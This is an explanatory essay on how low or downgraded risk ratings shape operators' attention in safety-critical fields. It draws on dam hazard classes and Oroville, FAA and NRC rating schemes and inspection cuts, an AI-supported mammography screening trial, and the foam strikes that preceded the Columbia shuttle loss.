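# How risk ratings affect the attention of operators in safety-critical engineering

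## What risk ratings are and what they change

A risk rating is a named category, such as "low", "major" or "Category IV", that someone gives to a system, a part, a possible failure or an inspection finding. Engineers and regulators use ratings to decide how strongly to build something, how often to inspect it and how many people to assign to it. They use such categories for dams, aircraft, nuclear plants and biological laboratories, and AI developers have begun to sort their models similarly by dangerous ability. The question is whether a low rating, or a downgrade (a change to a less serious category), makes operators look less often, notice less when they look, or respond more slowly to what they notice. "Operators" here means anyone who runs, inspects, maintains or oversees the system. The Independent Forensic Team (2018) found that a 2014 review at Oroville Dam in California had essentially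 identified the spillway failure that began in February 2017, but had put it in the lowest category and ruled it out.

The rating may have caused the inattention, or the people who chose the category may already have stopped worrying about the spillway, in which case the rating only recorded their confidence. To distinguish these explanations, we need to be clear about what ratings describe and how they could change people's behaviour.

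### Likelihood, consequence and condition

A risk rating can describe how likely a failure is, how much harm it would do, or what state the system is in now. Some ratings combine these, and the labels rarely make clear which is meant.

People often misread the US classification of dams. In its *Federal Guidelines for Dam Safety* (1998), the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) sorts dams by "hazard potential", meaning the harm that a failure would cause. Failure of a low hazard potential dam would probably kill nobody and would do limited damage, mostly to the owner's property. Failure of a significant hazard potential dam would probably kill nobody either, but could cause wider economic loss, environmental damage or disruption of essential services. Failure of a high hazard potential dam would probably kill at least one person, whatever the other losses.

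FEMA states that a dam's hazard potential rating "does not reflect in any way on the current condition of the dam". The state dam regulator's page, Hawaii DLNR's *Hazard Potential*, adds that the rating does not indicate the likelihood of failure either. A crumbling dam above empty pasture can therefore have low hazard potential, while a well-built dam above a town has high hazard potential. The committee that wrote the federal definitions wanted the word "potential" in every class name so that the public would not mistake the rating for a current safety concern.

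A consequence rating can also change when the dam itself does not. FEMA's *Risk Exposure and Residual Risk Related to Dams* (2018) uses the term "hazard creep" for cases where developers build houses in the area that a breach would flood, and a low-hazard dam becomes a high-hazard one. The federal definitions don't count the occasional hiker or angler downstream, so a dam can be rated low-hazard even if people sometimes pass through the area below it.

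A dam's present condition is rated on a separate scale. FEMA's *Condition Assessment as Used in the National Inventory of Dams* lists four grades plus "not rated". A satisfactory dam has no recognised deficiency under any expected load. A fair dam has none in normal operation, though a rare flood or earthquake might expose one. A poor dam has a deficiency that matters in normal operation, or enough uncertainty about a critical matter to need investigation. An unsatisfactory dam needs immediate or emergency repair. "Not rated" can mean simply that nobody has inspected the dam, so it does not imply that the dam is sound.

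A "low hazard" rating doesn't measure how likely a structure is to fail. An inspector who reads it as "unlikely to fail" is misled about the structure and may watch less closely for signs of failure.

### The scales

Hazard potential applies to a whole dam project, with no separate class for each part. For the parts, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates non-federal hydropower dams, relies on potential failure modes. A potential failure mode is a described sequence of events by which a dam or one of its parts could fail, written out step by step from the first crack or seep to the final release of water. Blackett (2015), in *Potential Failure Modes Analysis (PFMA)*, a set of FERC training slides, explained the four categories into which a review team sorts them:

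- Category I covers the failure modes of greatest significance, where the team can point to a real weakness and a believable path to failure. They need frequent monitoring.
- Category II covers failure modes of lesser significance and likelihood, which still need regular monitoring.
- Category III means that the team lacks the information to decide. The owner must give FERC a plan and schedule for getting it.
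- Category IV means ruled out, because the failure is physically impossible or too remote to be credible.

Category III marks a gap in knowledge and could hide a failure mode of any seriousness, so the category numbers are not quite a ranking. The difference between Categories I and II can also be small. Blackett gives the same seepage failure, in almost the same words, as an example of both. It is Category I if monitoring has found seepage at a certain reservoir level, and Category II if nobody has seen any but the construction data give some cause for concern. A failure mode does not belong in Category IV, the bottom category, if anyone can name a measure that would reduce the risk.

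More recently, FERC's *Engineering Guidelines for the Evaluation of Hydropower Projects* (2021) use a longer list of labels, including urgent, credible, insufficient information, clearly negligible and ruled out. "Clearly negligible" now has a numerical threshold, an annual chance below one in a million. "Ruled out" means either that the failure mode cannot physically happen, or that it can happen but does not meet the definition of failure. FERC has since widened that definition with Oroville in mind.

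Other dam ratings explicitly combine likelihood and consequence. California Department of Water Resources' *Oroville Risk Analysis* describes a grid with annual likelihood on one axis, from "remote" (less than one in ten million) to "certain" (more than one in ten), and expected deaths on the other. An independent team reduced 630 candidate failure modes to 189 and placed them on the grid. Sixteen could have killed a thousand people or more, and all sixteen had low or very low likelihood. The grid shows both facts, whereas a one-word rating of "low" would have left out the possible deaths.

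In aviation, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) first rates the severity of a failure condition by its effect on the aircraft, its occupants and its crew, then derives how rare the failure has to be. The FAA's current limits (Federal Register, 2024) are orders of magnitude. The last column gives the usual design assurance level, a grade for how rigorously a developer must specify, build and check software and complex electronics. Engineers need this grade because they cannot sensibly assign an hourly failure rate to a design mistake.

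| Severity | Effect | Highest average probability per flight hour | Design assurance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Prevents continued safe flight and landing | 1 in 1 billion | A |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin, or a crew too burdened to do its tasks reliably | 1 in 10 million | B |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin or rise in crew workload | 1 in 100,000 | C |
| Minor | Slight, with crew actions well within their abilities | No limit in the rule | D |

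Failures with no safety effect get level E. The probabilities are requirements the designer must meet, not measurements of how often failures happen. Downgrading a failure from hazardous to major allows it to happen a hundred times as often. The older FAA rule had no hazardous class, so "major" covered four orders of magnitude, from one in a billion to one in 100,000, until industry practice and then the 2024 rule split it.

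The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses a binary rating for equipment and a graded one for deficiencies. Equipment is "safety-related" if the plant relies on it, during and after the accidents the plant was designed to withstand, to keep the reactor's coolant boundary intact, to shut the reactor down and keep it shut down, or to limit a release of radiation off site. The Commission's inspectors rate each deficiency they find as green, white, yellow or red. For findings that bear on reactor damage, the colour depends on the estimated increase in the yearly chance of core damage: green is below one in a million, white is up to one in 100,000, yellow is up to one in 10,000, and red is above that. A green finding has very low safety significance, and the plant's owner normally corrects it without extra inspection by the Commission.

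The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the National Institutes of Health define four biosafety levels, each describing a set of precautions. Level 1 is for microbes not known to consistently cause disease in healthy adults, and level 2 is for those that cause moderately hazardous human disease. Level 3 is for agents that can cause serious or lethal disease if inhaled. Level 4 is for exotic agents that threaten life and often have no vaccine or treatment. The level depends on the procedure as well as the organism, so the same microbe may need different levels for different work.

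### Hits, misses and false alarms

Vigilance is sustained readiness to notice and act on rare signs of trouble. Psychologists measure it by comparing what a person reported with what was there. A hit is trouble that the operator reports, a miss is trouble that the operator fails to report, and a false alarm is a report when nothing is wrong. Hits alone are a poor measure because an inspector who reports every hairline crack as a failing dam never misses a real failure, but the false alarms make the reports useless.

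Between seeing and reporting stands the criterion, which is how much evidence a person needs before saying that something is wrong. Signal detection theory, the standard mathematics of such judgements, gives the best place to put it. Let *p* be the chance that trouble is present, and let *L* be how many times more probable the evidence is if trouble is present than if it is not. To keep expected costs lowest, the operator should report trouble when

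*L* > ((1 − *p*) / *p*) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

If trouble is present one time in a hundred and a miss is as bad as a false alarm, the evidence has to favour trouble by more than 99 to 1 to justify an alarm. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the evidence only has to favour trouble by more than 1 to 1.

Ratings of likelihood and consequence should be kept apart because the first affects *p* in this formula and the second affects the cost of a miss. Someone who takes "low hazard potential" to mean both harmless and unlikely raises the bar for evidence twice on the basis of one fact. Demanding more evidence about a low-rated item need not be careless, since a higher bar is the correct response when the rating is right. But the same reasonable habit produces misses when the rating is wrong or out of date, and the two situations look alike to the operator.

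### Three routes from rating to behaviour

Risk ratings have their most visible effect through rules. Most safety regulators follow some version of a graded approach, the principle that scrutiny and safeguards should be in proportion to rated risk. FEMA left inspection priorities for dams to each regulator, so the federal hazard classes do not set them directly. According to FEMA's *Dam Awareness* (2018), state officials use the class to set design requirements and the frequency of maintenance and inspections. In aviation, the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) varies the depth of safety analysis with severity class. A rating can also determine requirements for redundancy, training and staffing.

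In aviation, a severity class can also directly determine an inspection interval. A latent failure is one that stays hidden until someone checks for it. Where one latent failure plus one further failure would be catastrophic, and the designer cannot practically eliminate the combination, the rule in the Federal Register limits the chance that the latent failure is present to one in a thousand. If a latent failure arises once in a million flight hours, mechanics must check for it at least every thousand hours, because the chance that it is present is roughly its hourly rate multiplied by the hours since the last check. If the designer had rated the combined effect as major, that limit would not apply, and equally attentive mechanics would check less often.

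A rating can also lead operators to expect no fault, so that they notice less even when the inspection schedule stays the same. They may search for less time, require more evidence before calling a stain a leak, or spend hours explaining away an odd reading. This can happen without a written rule, and an inspection log would not reveal it, because the log records that somebody looked but not how well.

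Omitting a failure mode from a dam's monitoring plan removes it from view. Under FERC's scheme, the surveillance and monitoring plan must include Category I and II failure modes but need not include those in Category IV. Reviewers are still supposed to reconsider the omitted ones. Blackett told reviewers to re-examine every existing failure mode, including Category IV, and wanted visual monitoring for all failure modes involving internal erosion, whatever their category. FERC now gives similar advice about re-evaluating clearly negligible failure modes. In practice, reviews can fall short of this without anyone intending it. The Independent Forensic Team found that Oroville's five-year reviews tended to concentrate on what had changed since the previous review. Under that habit, nothing prompts reviewers to reconsider a failure mode that someone has ruled out and that shows no visible change.

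The three routes change the chance of missing a fault in different ways. If an inspector has a chance *h* of spotting a fault on each visit, and visits are independent, the chance of missing it on all *n* visits is (1 − *h*)<sup>*n*</sup>. If *h* is 0.5, a figure chosen only for illustration, four visits a year leave a 6% chance of missing the fault all year. A rule that cuts the visits to one raises that to 50%. If expectation instead lowers *h* to 0.3 and the four visits continue, the chance is 24%. Omission sets *n* to zero for that fault, so the inspector's skill makes no difference. Real visits are less independent than this, since people tend to overlook the same thing twice. If an accident report records only that "nobody noticed", any of the three routes could be the explanation, and more frequent visits would do little to catch a fault in an item that is not on the inspector's list.

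People who accept this still disagree about whether low ratings do harm. Some argue that attention is scarce and should follow risk, so operators who look less at low-rated items are using the system as intended. Others argue that people take a low or lowered rating as permission to stop looking, and so miss the cases in which the rating is wrong. Still others accept the need for ratings but blame the categories, which they say are so coarse that very different dangers get the same label.

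## The case for ratings: attention is scarce and should follow risk

Supporters of the graded approach argue that it is a mistake to treat everything as equally serious. A regulator has a limited number of inspectors, and time they spend on harmless parts is time they cannot spend on dangerous ones.

Nuclear regulators have built this into their rules. In its safety standards, the International Atomic Energy Agency asks regulators to match the strictness of controls to how likely a loss of control is and how much harm it would do. In the United States, a 2004 rule, 10 CFR 50.69, lets plant owners apply the idea to individual pieces of equipment. The owner considers both whether an item is safety-related and how much it contributes to the risk of the whole plant. Safety-related items that contribute little are exempt from many special requirements for quality assurance and testing, though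 the owner must still have reasonable confidence that they will work. The sorting can also add work, because if a pump outside the safety-related class turns out to contribute a lot to plant risk, the owner has to treat it accordingly.

At airports, the shortage of attention causes queues. After the attacks of September 2001, the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs US checkpoints, mostly screened all passengers the same way. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Risk-Based Approaches to Airline Passenger Screening* (2014), the agency couldn't fix the resulting delays just by adding lanes and staff, because airports were short of space and Congress had limited hiring. Kip Hawley, a former head of the TSA, called the system "brittle where it needs to be supple" and said screeners were so afraid of missing the smallest prohibited item that they were likely to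 miss the big picture.

Sheldon Jacobson, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, went further and argued that intensive screening of everyone makes flying less safe. In the university's *Risk-based passenger screening could make air travel safer*, Jacobson reasons that people who don't know where the next threat will come from overestimate the risk of passengers in general. They then spend most of their effort on harmless travellers, and too many dangerous ones get too little scrutiny. Jacobson and Adrian Lee wrote three algorithms for estimating risk across the whole passenger population. In their simulations, expected security rose when screening followed relative risk. This supports matching screening to risk, provided the risk scores carry some information, but a simulation can't establish that any real programme has stopped an attack.

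### A worked example

Suppose inspectors are responsible for 1,000 parts and have time to check 200. Engineers have rated 100 of the parts high-risk, and those contain 5 defects in total. They have rated the other 900 low-risk, and those contain 1.8 defects in total on average. Assume that checking a part always reveals any defect in it.

Inspectors who choose parts at random will check a fifth of everything and find about a fifth of the 6.8 defects, or 1.4. Inspectors who check all the high-rated parts, and spend their other 100 checks on low-rated ones, will find

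5 + (100 / 900) × 1.8 = 5.2

The ratings don't have to be very good for this to work. Suppose engineers wrongly rate the parts that contain half of the five defects low, and the same number of sound parts high. The high group now contains 2.5 defects and the low group 4.3. The same plan finds 2.5 + (100 / 900) × 4.3, or about 3.0, which is still twice as many as random choice. Engineers would have to misplace about 86% of the five defects before random choice did as well.

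With the bad ratings, inspectors miss 3.8 defects, all of them in the 800 low-rated parts that nobody checked. Random choice misses more (5.4), but it doesn't systematically neglect any group of parts. Inspectors won't quickly discover this problem from their own records either. If they checked 100 low-rated parts, the chance of finding at least one defect would be about 18% with good ratings and about 38% with the bad ones, so one round of inspections could easily find no defects in either case.

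### One reader instead of two

The best field evidence that people can safely give low-rated cases less attention comes from breast cancer screening. Two radiologists normally read every mammogram in the Swedish programme. The MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested whether one was enough for most women. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites in south-west Sweden to standard double reading or AI-supported reading. In the AI-supported group, software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, about 7% of the total.

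*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the cancers found and the workload. The main test came later because the researchers had to wait for interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) reported those results.

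| Outcome | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers found at screening) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer not recalled) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

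In the AI-supported group, radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, with almost the same number of false alarms. Interval cancers are the best measure of what they missed. The researchers had decided in advance to accept up to 20% more of these in the AI-supported group. They observed 12% fewer, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% fewer to 18% more. The whole interval is within the 20% limit, so the new procedure met the researchers' criterion, but the trial doesn't establish that it reduces interval cancers.

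A second reading of low-scoring examinations adds little because radiologists rarely find cancer in them. In an interim count of the trial's first 80,000 women, they found one cancer for every 14 examinations that scored 10, and about one for every 5,000 that scored 7 or less.

It is less clear how far this applies to other low ratings, because the software both chose the number of readers and marked suspicious areas on examinations that scored 8 or more. The trial tested these functions together, and the marks may account for much of the gain in detection. A radiologist also still looked at every mammogram, whereas a dam owner who drops a ruled-out failure mode from the monitoring plan reduces scrutiny much further.

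Hernström and colleagues deliberately let the radiologists see the risk scores too, hoping to create what they called a "beneficial bias". They wanted readers to raise fewer false alarms on low-scoring examinations, knowing that cancer was rare among them, and to miss fewer cancers on high-scoring ones. In terms of signal detection theory, they were trying to shift the criterion. Critics of low ratings worry about this shift because people tend to miss more targets when targets are rare (the prevalence effect). The overall results are reassuring, but they don't show whether radiologists overlooked visible cancers in the low-scoring group. Kristina Lång, who led the trial, told Allegretto (*AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*) that the team was running the software on the control group's examinations to find out, and reviewing the interval cancers to see which had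 been visible.

*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading of mammograms* reports how the software version used in the Swedish trial scored past examinations in Norway. It gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, but to only 45.0% of the interval cancers. Some interval cancers grow too late to be visible at screening, so a lower score wasn't always an error. Still, the rating was much better at picking out the cancers that radiologists were already finding than the ones they weren't.

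### Cutting inspections at US nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) is now acting on similar reasoning, without a control group. Its Reactor Oversight Process, which dates from 2000, includes a baseline programme of inspections at every plant. In July 2025 the agency told inspectors to complete the minimum number of samples that each procedure allows, instead of aiming for an average number as before. The same package of changes moved cybersecurity inspections from every two years to every three. In February 2026 the NRC's executive director for operations asked the commissioners to approve a much larger change. *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (King, 2026) gives the combined reduction in direct inspection as 38%.

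| Area | Hours a year at a typical site | Hours a year proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor safety | 1,145 | 797 |
| Problem correction, performance indicators and event follow-up | 327 | 165 |
| Security | 287 | 149 |
| Emergency preparedness | 144 | 63 |
| Radiation protection | 115 | 71 |
| Total | 2,018 | 1,245 |

*Staff Requirements* (Herrera, 2026) records that the commissioners approved the plan on 25 March 2026 with two notable changes. King had proposed a 175-hour engineering inspection every year, but the commissioners made it every three years. This cuts the average time spent on engineering inspections from 280 hours a year to about 58. The commissioners also kept a team inspection that King wanted to abolish, in which outside inspectors examine how well an owner finds and fixes its own problems. It will take place every three years, with a smaller team and a narrower scope. In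 April they approved a separate overhaul of security inspections. The NRC will stop leading mock attacks on plants by 2028 and will watch the owners run them instead (Nuclear News, *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs*, 2026).

King's main reason was that plants have become safer. Events that could have been the first steps towards reactor damage fell by about 60% over 25 years. Unplanned shutdowns since 2020 have been about half as frequent as in the programme's first five years. The average yearly number of findings more serious than green has been about 70% lower since 2015 than in 2000–2014. Yet inspection hours were only 7% lower than in 2000. The staff also tried to make the cuts follow risk. Fires inside a plant contribute a lot to the estimated chance of core damage, so fire inspections lose few hours. Emergency preparedness, where inspectors had found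 few significant problems, loses more than half its hours. Jeremy Groom, a senior NRC official, made the same argument in a video to staff. He said that inspections of security, radiation protection and emergency preparedness "don't yield a lot of findings" because owners run those programmes well (Nilsen, 2026, *Trump has undermined the agency tasked with making sure America never has another nuclear meltdown*).

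Politics also mattered, because Congress had told the NRC in the ADVANCE Act of 2024 to make its oversight more efficient, and the president had told it in a 2025 executive order to reduce unnecessary burdens on industry.

The approved changes also raise the threshold at which inspectors write up a green finding, the least serious colour. Under King's proposal, a fault generally must have had an actual effect to qualify, such as an unplanned shutdown or a safety system that would not have worked. A loss of safety margin that leaves the equipment operable counts as minor, though owners must still correct it. The staff expected the change to leave more attention for serious issues, as Hawley argued about small prohibited items.

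The nuclear case goes beyond the argument about scarcity because all five areas in the table lose hours. Scarcity is a reason to move effort from low-risk areas to high-risk ones. Reducing effort everywhere also depends on the claim that the plants now need less inspection overall, but they built up their good record while the inspections were running. In the worked example, a 38% cut would reduce the 200 checks to 124. If all the cuts come from the low-rated parts and the ratings are good, inspectors would find only about 0.15 fewer defects on average. If half the high group's defects are misrated, that loss would more than double, and the chance that checks of low-rated parts find any defect would fall from 38% to about 11%.

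Commissioner Bradley Crowell approved the plan but thought the comparison of hours misleading. In *Commissioner Crowell's Comments on SECY-26-0014*, he pointed out that baseline inspection had peaked near 2,400 hours per site between 2007 and 2012, so the NRC had already cut it substantially. His objection also supports King's case a little, because serious findings and unplanned shutdowns stayed well below their early levels after hours fell from that peak. The shutdowns are better evidence than the findings, since inspectors find fewer problems when they spend less time looking. Green findings, for example, hit a low in 2020, when the pandemic disrupted inspections, and then rose again. King acknowledged that green findings were an unreliable guide and put more weight on shutdowns, precursor events and serious findings.

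### What the argument depends on

The ratings have to be reasonably accurate, and sometimes even people close to the system don't know whether they are. Scurich, John and Burns, in *Enhancing Aviation Security Through the Use of Signal Detection Theory*, studied how the TSA might choose passengers for quicker screening. They had no data to estimate how accurate its risk scores were, so they worked out what different levels of accuracy would mean. They measured accuracy by *d′*, the gap between the average score of low-risk passengers and that of everyone else, in standard deviations. If the two groups are the same size and both kinds of error are equally bad, scores with a *d′* of 1 misclassify about 30% of passengers, and scores with a *d′* of 2 about 15%. Common diagnostic tests, including those for cervical and prostate cancer, mostly have a *d′* between 1 and 2.

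Greater caution quickly reduces the screening effort that a risk score saves. If the TSA allowed only 1% of the passengers who are not low-risk into the faster queue, a score with a *d′* of 1 would send about 90% of low-risk passengers to the ordinary queue.

Defenders can answer that even poor ratings beat random choice, as in the worked example. Critics of the nuclear cuts object more specifically that the NRC judged some inspections by the wrong measure. The staff had noted that over ten years, none of the 12 findings rated white (one step above green) in the area of problem correction came from the team inspection they wanted to abolish. Crowell replied that the team's job is to check whether the owner's system for catching problems works, so that serious ones don't develop. *Commissioner Marzano's Vote on SECY-26-0014* (Marzano, 2026) argues similarly that most findings from engineering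 inspections are minor because inspectors look for equipment that is close to failing but hasn't failed yet. We can't tell from a long run of minor findings alone whether an area is safe or inspectors keep catching faults early.

Someone also has to keep checking the low-rated group. At airports the main reason is deterrence. Scurich and colleagues learned that the TSA selects passengers partly at random, so a passenger with a good score sometimes gets ordinary screening and an attacker can't count on avoiding it. Deterrence doesn't apply to a corroded valve, so in engineering the reason for such checks is to find ratings that are wrong. King kept every area of the original programme open to inspection and assumed at least two resident inspectors at each plant.

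Critics doubt that this is enough. Marzano warned that resident inspectors would take on work that specialists from regional offices had done, and would need training and technical support. King himself listed as drawbacks that inspectors might miss some latent faults without large teams examining a plant's design in depth, and that they might be slower to spot early signs of decline. There may also be fewer experienced people to do the checking. Crowell told senators in May 2026 that the NRC had lost 510 employees in 16 months and hired 59, according to FedScoop's *NRC efficiency plan to reuse DOE, DOD data met with skepticism*.

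Finally, a missed defect in the low-rated group has to be tolerable. In the worked example, a high-rated part is 25 times as likely to contain a defect as a low-rated one, so checking the high-rated part is the better use of time unless a defect in the low-rated part would do more than 25 times the harm. A rating can identify such parts only if it covers harm as well as likelihood, as Oroville's grid does with expected deaths on its second axis.

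A missed fault in a reactor's emergency equipment could harm a whole region, whereas a missed cancer harms one woman, who may have another mammogram within two years. Allison Macfarlane, a former NRC chair, made this point to Nilsen by citing the Fukushima accident, before which the plant's operator had largely inspected itself for years. Stephen Burns, a former commissioner, was less alarmed and told Nilsen that reducing inspections was not "evil" in itself, as long as the agency checked afterwards that it had done the right thing. The NRC plans to assess the new programme by December 2028 and can restore inspections if safety performance declines significantly. This may be a weak test for engineering inspections because, as Marzano observed, their value appears only after something has gone wrong and the emergency equipment has to work. At most plants, that may not happen before 2028.

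## The case against: a lowered rating tells people to stop looking

The case for giving low-rated items less effort assumes that someone will still notice when one of them goes wrong. Critics argue that the rating makes this harder. An operator who knows that a fault is considered acceptable will tend to see the next instance as more of the same, even though it could equally be a sign that the rating is wrong. That operator can complete every scheduled inspection without learning anything from them.

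The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied this process in the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger. She called it the normalisation of deviance, in which people gradually accept a departure from requirements because nothing bad has happened yet. Engineers had not designed the rubber seals in the shuttle's booster rockets to erode. When hot gas eroded them on several flights, NASA took the safe landings as evidence that some erosion was tolerable. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated the loss, objected that erosion was "not something from which safety can be inferred". The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), on the next shuttle that NASA lost, repeats his objection.

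People who study such accidents disagree about why operators get used to warning signs. Vaughan, in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), argued that NASA's staff mostly followed the rules as they understood them and did not knowingly risk lives. Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher, describes a "drift into failure" through small compromises that each seem sensible to people short of time and money. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, puts more weight on open conflicts between goals. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, wrote that managers' claims to put safety first "are often belied by pressures on employees to bend safety rules". Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who investigated the loss of a British military aircraft, also blamed organisations, but singled out ten people for significant criticism.

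Ratings matter most in Vaughan's account, because a category is one way an organisation records what it has decided to regard as normal. Leveson could explain the same accidents by deadlines and budgets, and treat the category as incidental paperwork.

### How foam became a maintenance problem

A shuttle orbiter launched attached to a large tank of very cold liquid fuel and oxygen, covered in foam to stop ice from forming. NASA's original specification stated that "no debris shall emanate from the critical zone" of the tank, apart from the normal wearing away of its surface by heat. Designers therefore required the orbiter's heat shield to withstand only trivial impacts. On Columbia's first flight, in 1981, debris damaged so many heat-shield tiles that technicians had to replace more than 300. Debris damaged the orbiter on every later flight too, and the Columbia Accident Investigation Board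 concluded that foam probably caused most of the hits.

NASA's strictest response was to declare an In-Flight Anomaly, which required a named part of the organisation to solve the problem or prove it harmless before the next launch. Among the milder labels, an "accepted risk" was a known threat that NASA could not eliminate but considered unlikely to recur. "No safety-of-flight issue" meant that the problem did not threaten the crew or vehicle. An "in-family" problem was one that NASA had seen before and believed it understood. A "turnaround" issue called for repairs between flights.

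The table lists some of the main foam losses before Columbia's last flight. The bipod ramp was a thick piece of foam, shaped by hand, at the front fitting that joined the tank to the orbiter.

| Flight | Loss or damage | What NASA did |
|---|---|---|
| STS-7, June 1983 | 19 by 12 inch piece of bipod ramp | Declared an anomaly and closed it after repairing the orbiter |
| STS-32R, January 1990 | Five holes in the foam, one extending into the bipod ramp | Declared an anomaly and closed it after making vent holes in the foam |
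| STS-35, December 1990 | About ten areas of foam missing elsewhere on the tank | Declared an anomaly and closed it as "not a safety-of-flight concern" |
| STS-42, January 1992 | 159 hits on the heat shield | Declared an anomaly but launched the next shuttle before closing it |
| STS-50, June 1992 | 26 by 10 inch piece of bipod ramp, and the largest area of tile damage in shuttle history | One office called it an accepted risk, another called it no safety issue |
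| STS-56, April 1993 | Large area of tile damage | Declared an anomaly and closed it as in-family |
| STS-87, November 1997 | 308 hits, 109 of them over an inch across | Declared an anomaly, tried fixes over nine flights, then called the losses acceptable |
| STS-112, October 2002 | 4 by 5 by 12 inch piece of bipod ramp, which gouged a booster | Declared no anomaly and assigned an "action" to find the cause |

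NASA first called foam loss a turnaround issue in 1990. The downgrade didn't come from any one decision. After STS-7, engineers documented repairs to the orbiter but no fix for the cause of the foam loss, and later closures relied increasingly on earlier ones. The labels also stopped matching their definitions. If an accepted risk meant a threat unlikely to recur, foam loss hardly qualified, because it happened on most flights.

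The long run of safe landings was weaker evidence than it looked. Bipod ramps had shed foam on six known flights before Columbia's last, though NASA had overlooked two of these until the Board made it re-examine old film. If each foam loss had an independent one-in-five chance of destroying the orbiter, the chance of surviving all six would still be 0.8<sup>6</sup>, or 26%. A manager who counted every safe flight, including the many on which no large piece had come loose, would feel much more confident than those six flights justified.

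### The strike that NASA did not call an anomaly

After STS-112, the group that analysed launch photographs recommended declaring an In-Flight Anomaly, as NASA had for every earlier loss of bipod foam it knew about. The board responsible for such decisions refused. Ron Dittemore, the shuttle programme manager, chaired the meeting, and Linda Ham, who would lead the management team for Columbia's flight, attended. The board gave the tank's engineers until 5 December 2002 to find the cause, although the next shuttle, STS-113, was due to fly in November. It then allowed the deadline to move to after Columbia's flight.

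On 31 October the managers reviewed whether STS-113 could fly. In its slides, the tank project justified flying by saying that foam had never caused "safety of flight" damage in 112 flights and, falsely, that the ramp's design had not changed. NASA's safety office estimated a 99% chance that the same area would not shed foam. Counting one loss from two ramps over 61 flights gives roughly that figure. But the right-hand ramp had never shed foam on film, the 61 flights began just after an earlier loss, and cameras had missed many of the ramps. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board put the true rate at about one flight in ten.

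The unexplained foam loss two flights before Columbia's last mission, STS-107, was classed as an "action" rather than an In-Flight Anomaly. Programme rules required managers to discuss In-Flight Anomalies at the STS-107 pre-launch review, but not actions, and the review documents don't mention the foam loss. The classification kept the subject off the agenda, regardless of how alert the managers were.

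Columbia launched on 16 January 2003. About 82 seconds later, a piece of bipod foam roughly five times the volume of the STS-112 piece hit its left wing. Photo analysts spotted the strike the next day but had no clear view of any damage. Their chairman, Bob Page, asked Wayne Hale, a launch manager, to get military pictures of the wing in orbit. By that afternoon, before any analysis had begun, senior managers had indicated that they saw no safety issue and no need to work over the holiday weekend, but Boeing's engineers worked through it anyway.

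The engineers first classed the strike as "out-of-family", which should have led to a formal team following set procedures under the programme's managers. Instead, the group became an informal Debris Assessment Team, with little direction beyond a deadline. So the worrying label had less effect than the older, more reassuring one, at least on the people in charge.

The team estimated the damage with a computer model called Crater, which predicted a hole deeper than the tiles were thick. The engineers discounted this because Crater usually overestimated damage and didn't account for a tough layer at the bottom of each tile. Those were reasonable grounds for small impacts, but Crater's tests had used debris of up to 3 cubic inches, and this piece was about 400 times as large. For the reinforced panels on the wing's front edge, where the foam did the fatal damage, the team extrapolated from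 old ice tests. The Board thought the team might have concentrated on other areas partly because of a long-standing belief that foam couldn't damage these panels.

The team members were worried, knew their estimates were poor and wanted pictures. On 21 January a contractor's manager, Bob White, passed on a second request for them, and Rodney Rocha, the team's NASA co-chair, e-mailed a third. Rocha had just heard from another manager that the STS-113 review had not considered foam a safety-of-flight issue. Anyone who argued that it was one would have to contradict the most rigorous review in the shuttle programme.

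On 22 January Hale started requesting the pictures, but NASA cancelled the request within 90 minutes. Ham had asked several managers whether they had a "requirement" for pictures, and none did. She had not asked the Debris Assessment Team, which was analysing the strike. A contractor's manager told the team's other co-chair that NASA would seek pictures only for a "mandatory need". The engineers now had to show that the damage was bad before they could get the pictures they needed to assess it.

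Here the low rating seems to have raised the managers' criterion, though they still knew of the danger. That same day Ham asked whether NASA could say that foam was too light ever to cause safety-of-flight damage. Lambert Austin, who ran shuttle systems integration, answered "NO". Calvin Schomburg, whom managers treated as the expert on tiles, wrote that a large enough piece striking any of 200 to 400 tile locations could destroy the vehicle and kill the crew. But he expected only a gouge, like those earlier large pieces had made, and the only consequence he foresaw was the cost of replacing a few tiles.

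By 24 January the engineers had concluded that their analysis, which had large uncertainties, did not show a safety problem. A manager summarised the analysis for Ham's team without the charts. "It would be a turnaround issue only?" Ham asked, and the manager agreed. Nobody asked a technical question, and the official minutes omitted the discussion.

Five days later, William Readdy, the head of NASA's space flight office, heard that the military was still offering to take pictures. According to his memorandum, he accepted, but only at low priority, because Ham's team had rated the strike as not a safety-of-flight issue, and no pictures were taken. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board describes how hot air entered the hole in the wing on 1 February and melted the wing's structure. Columbia broke up 16 minutes before it was due to land, killing all seven astronauts.

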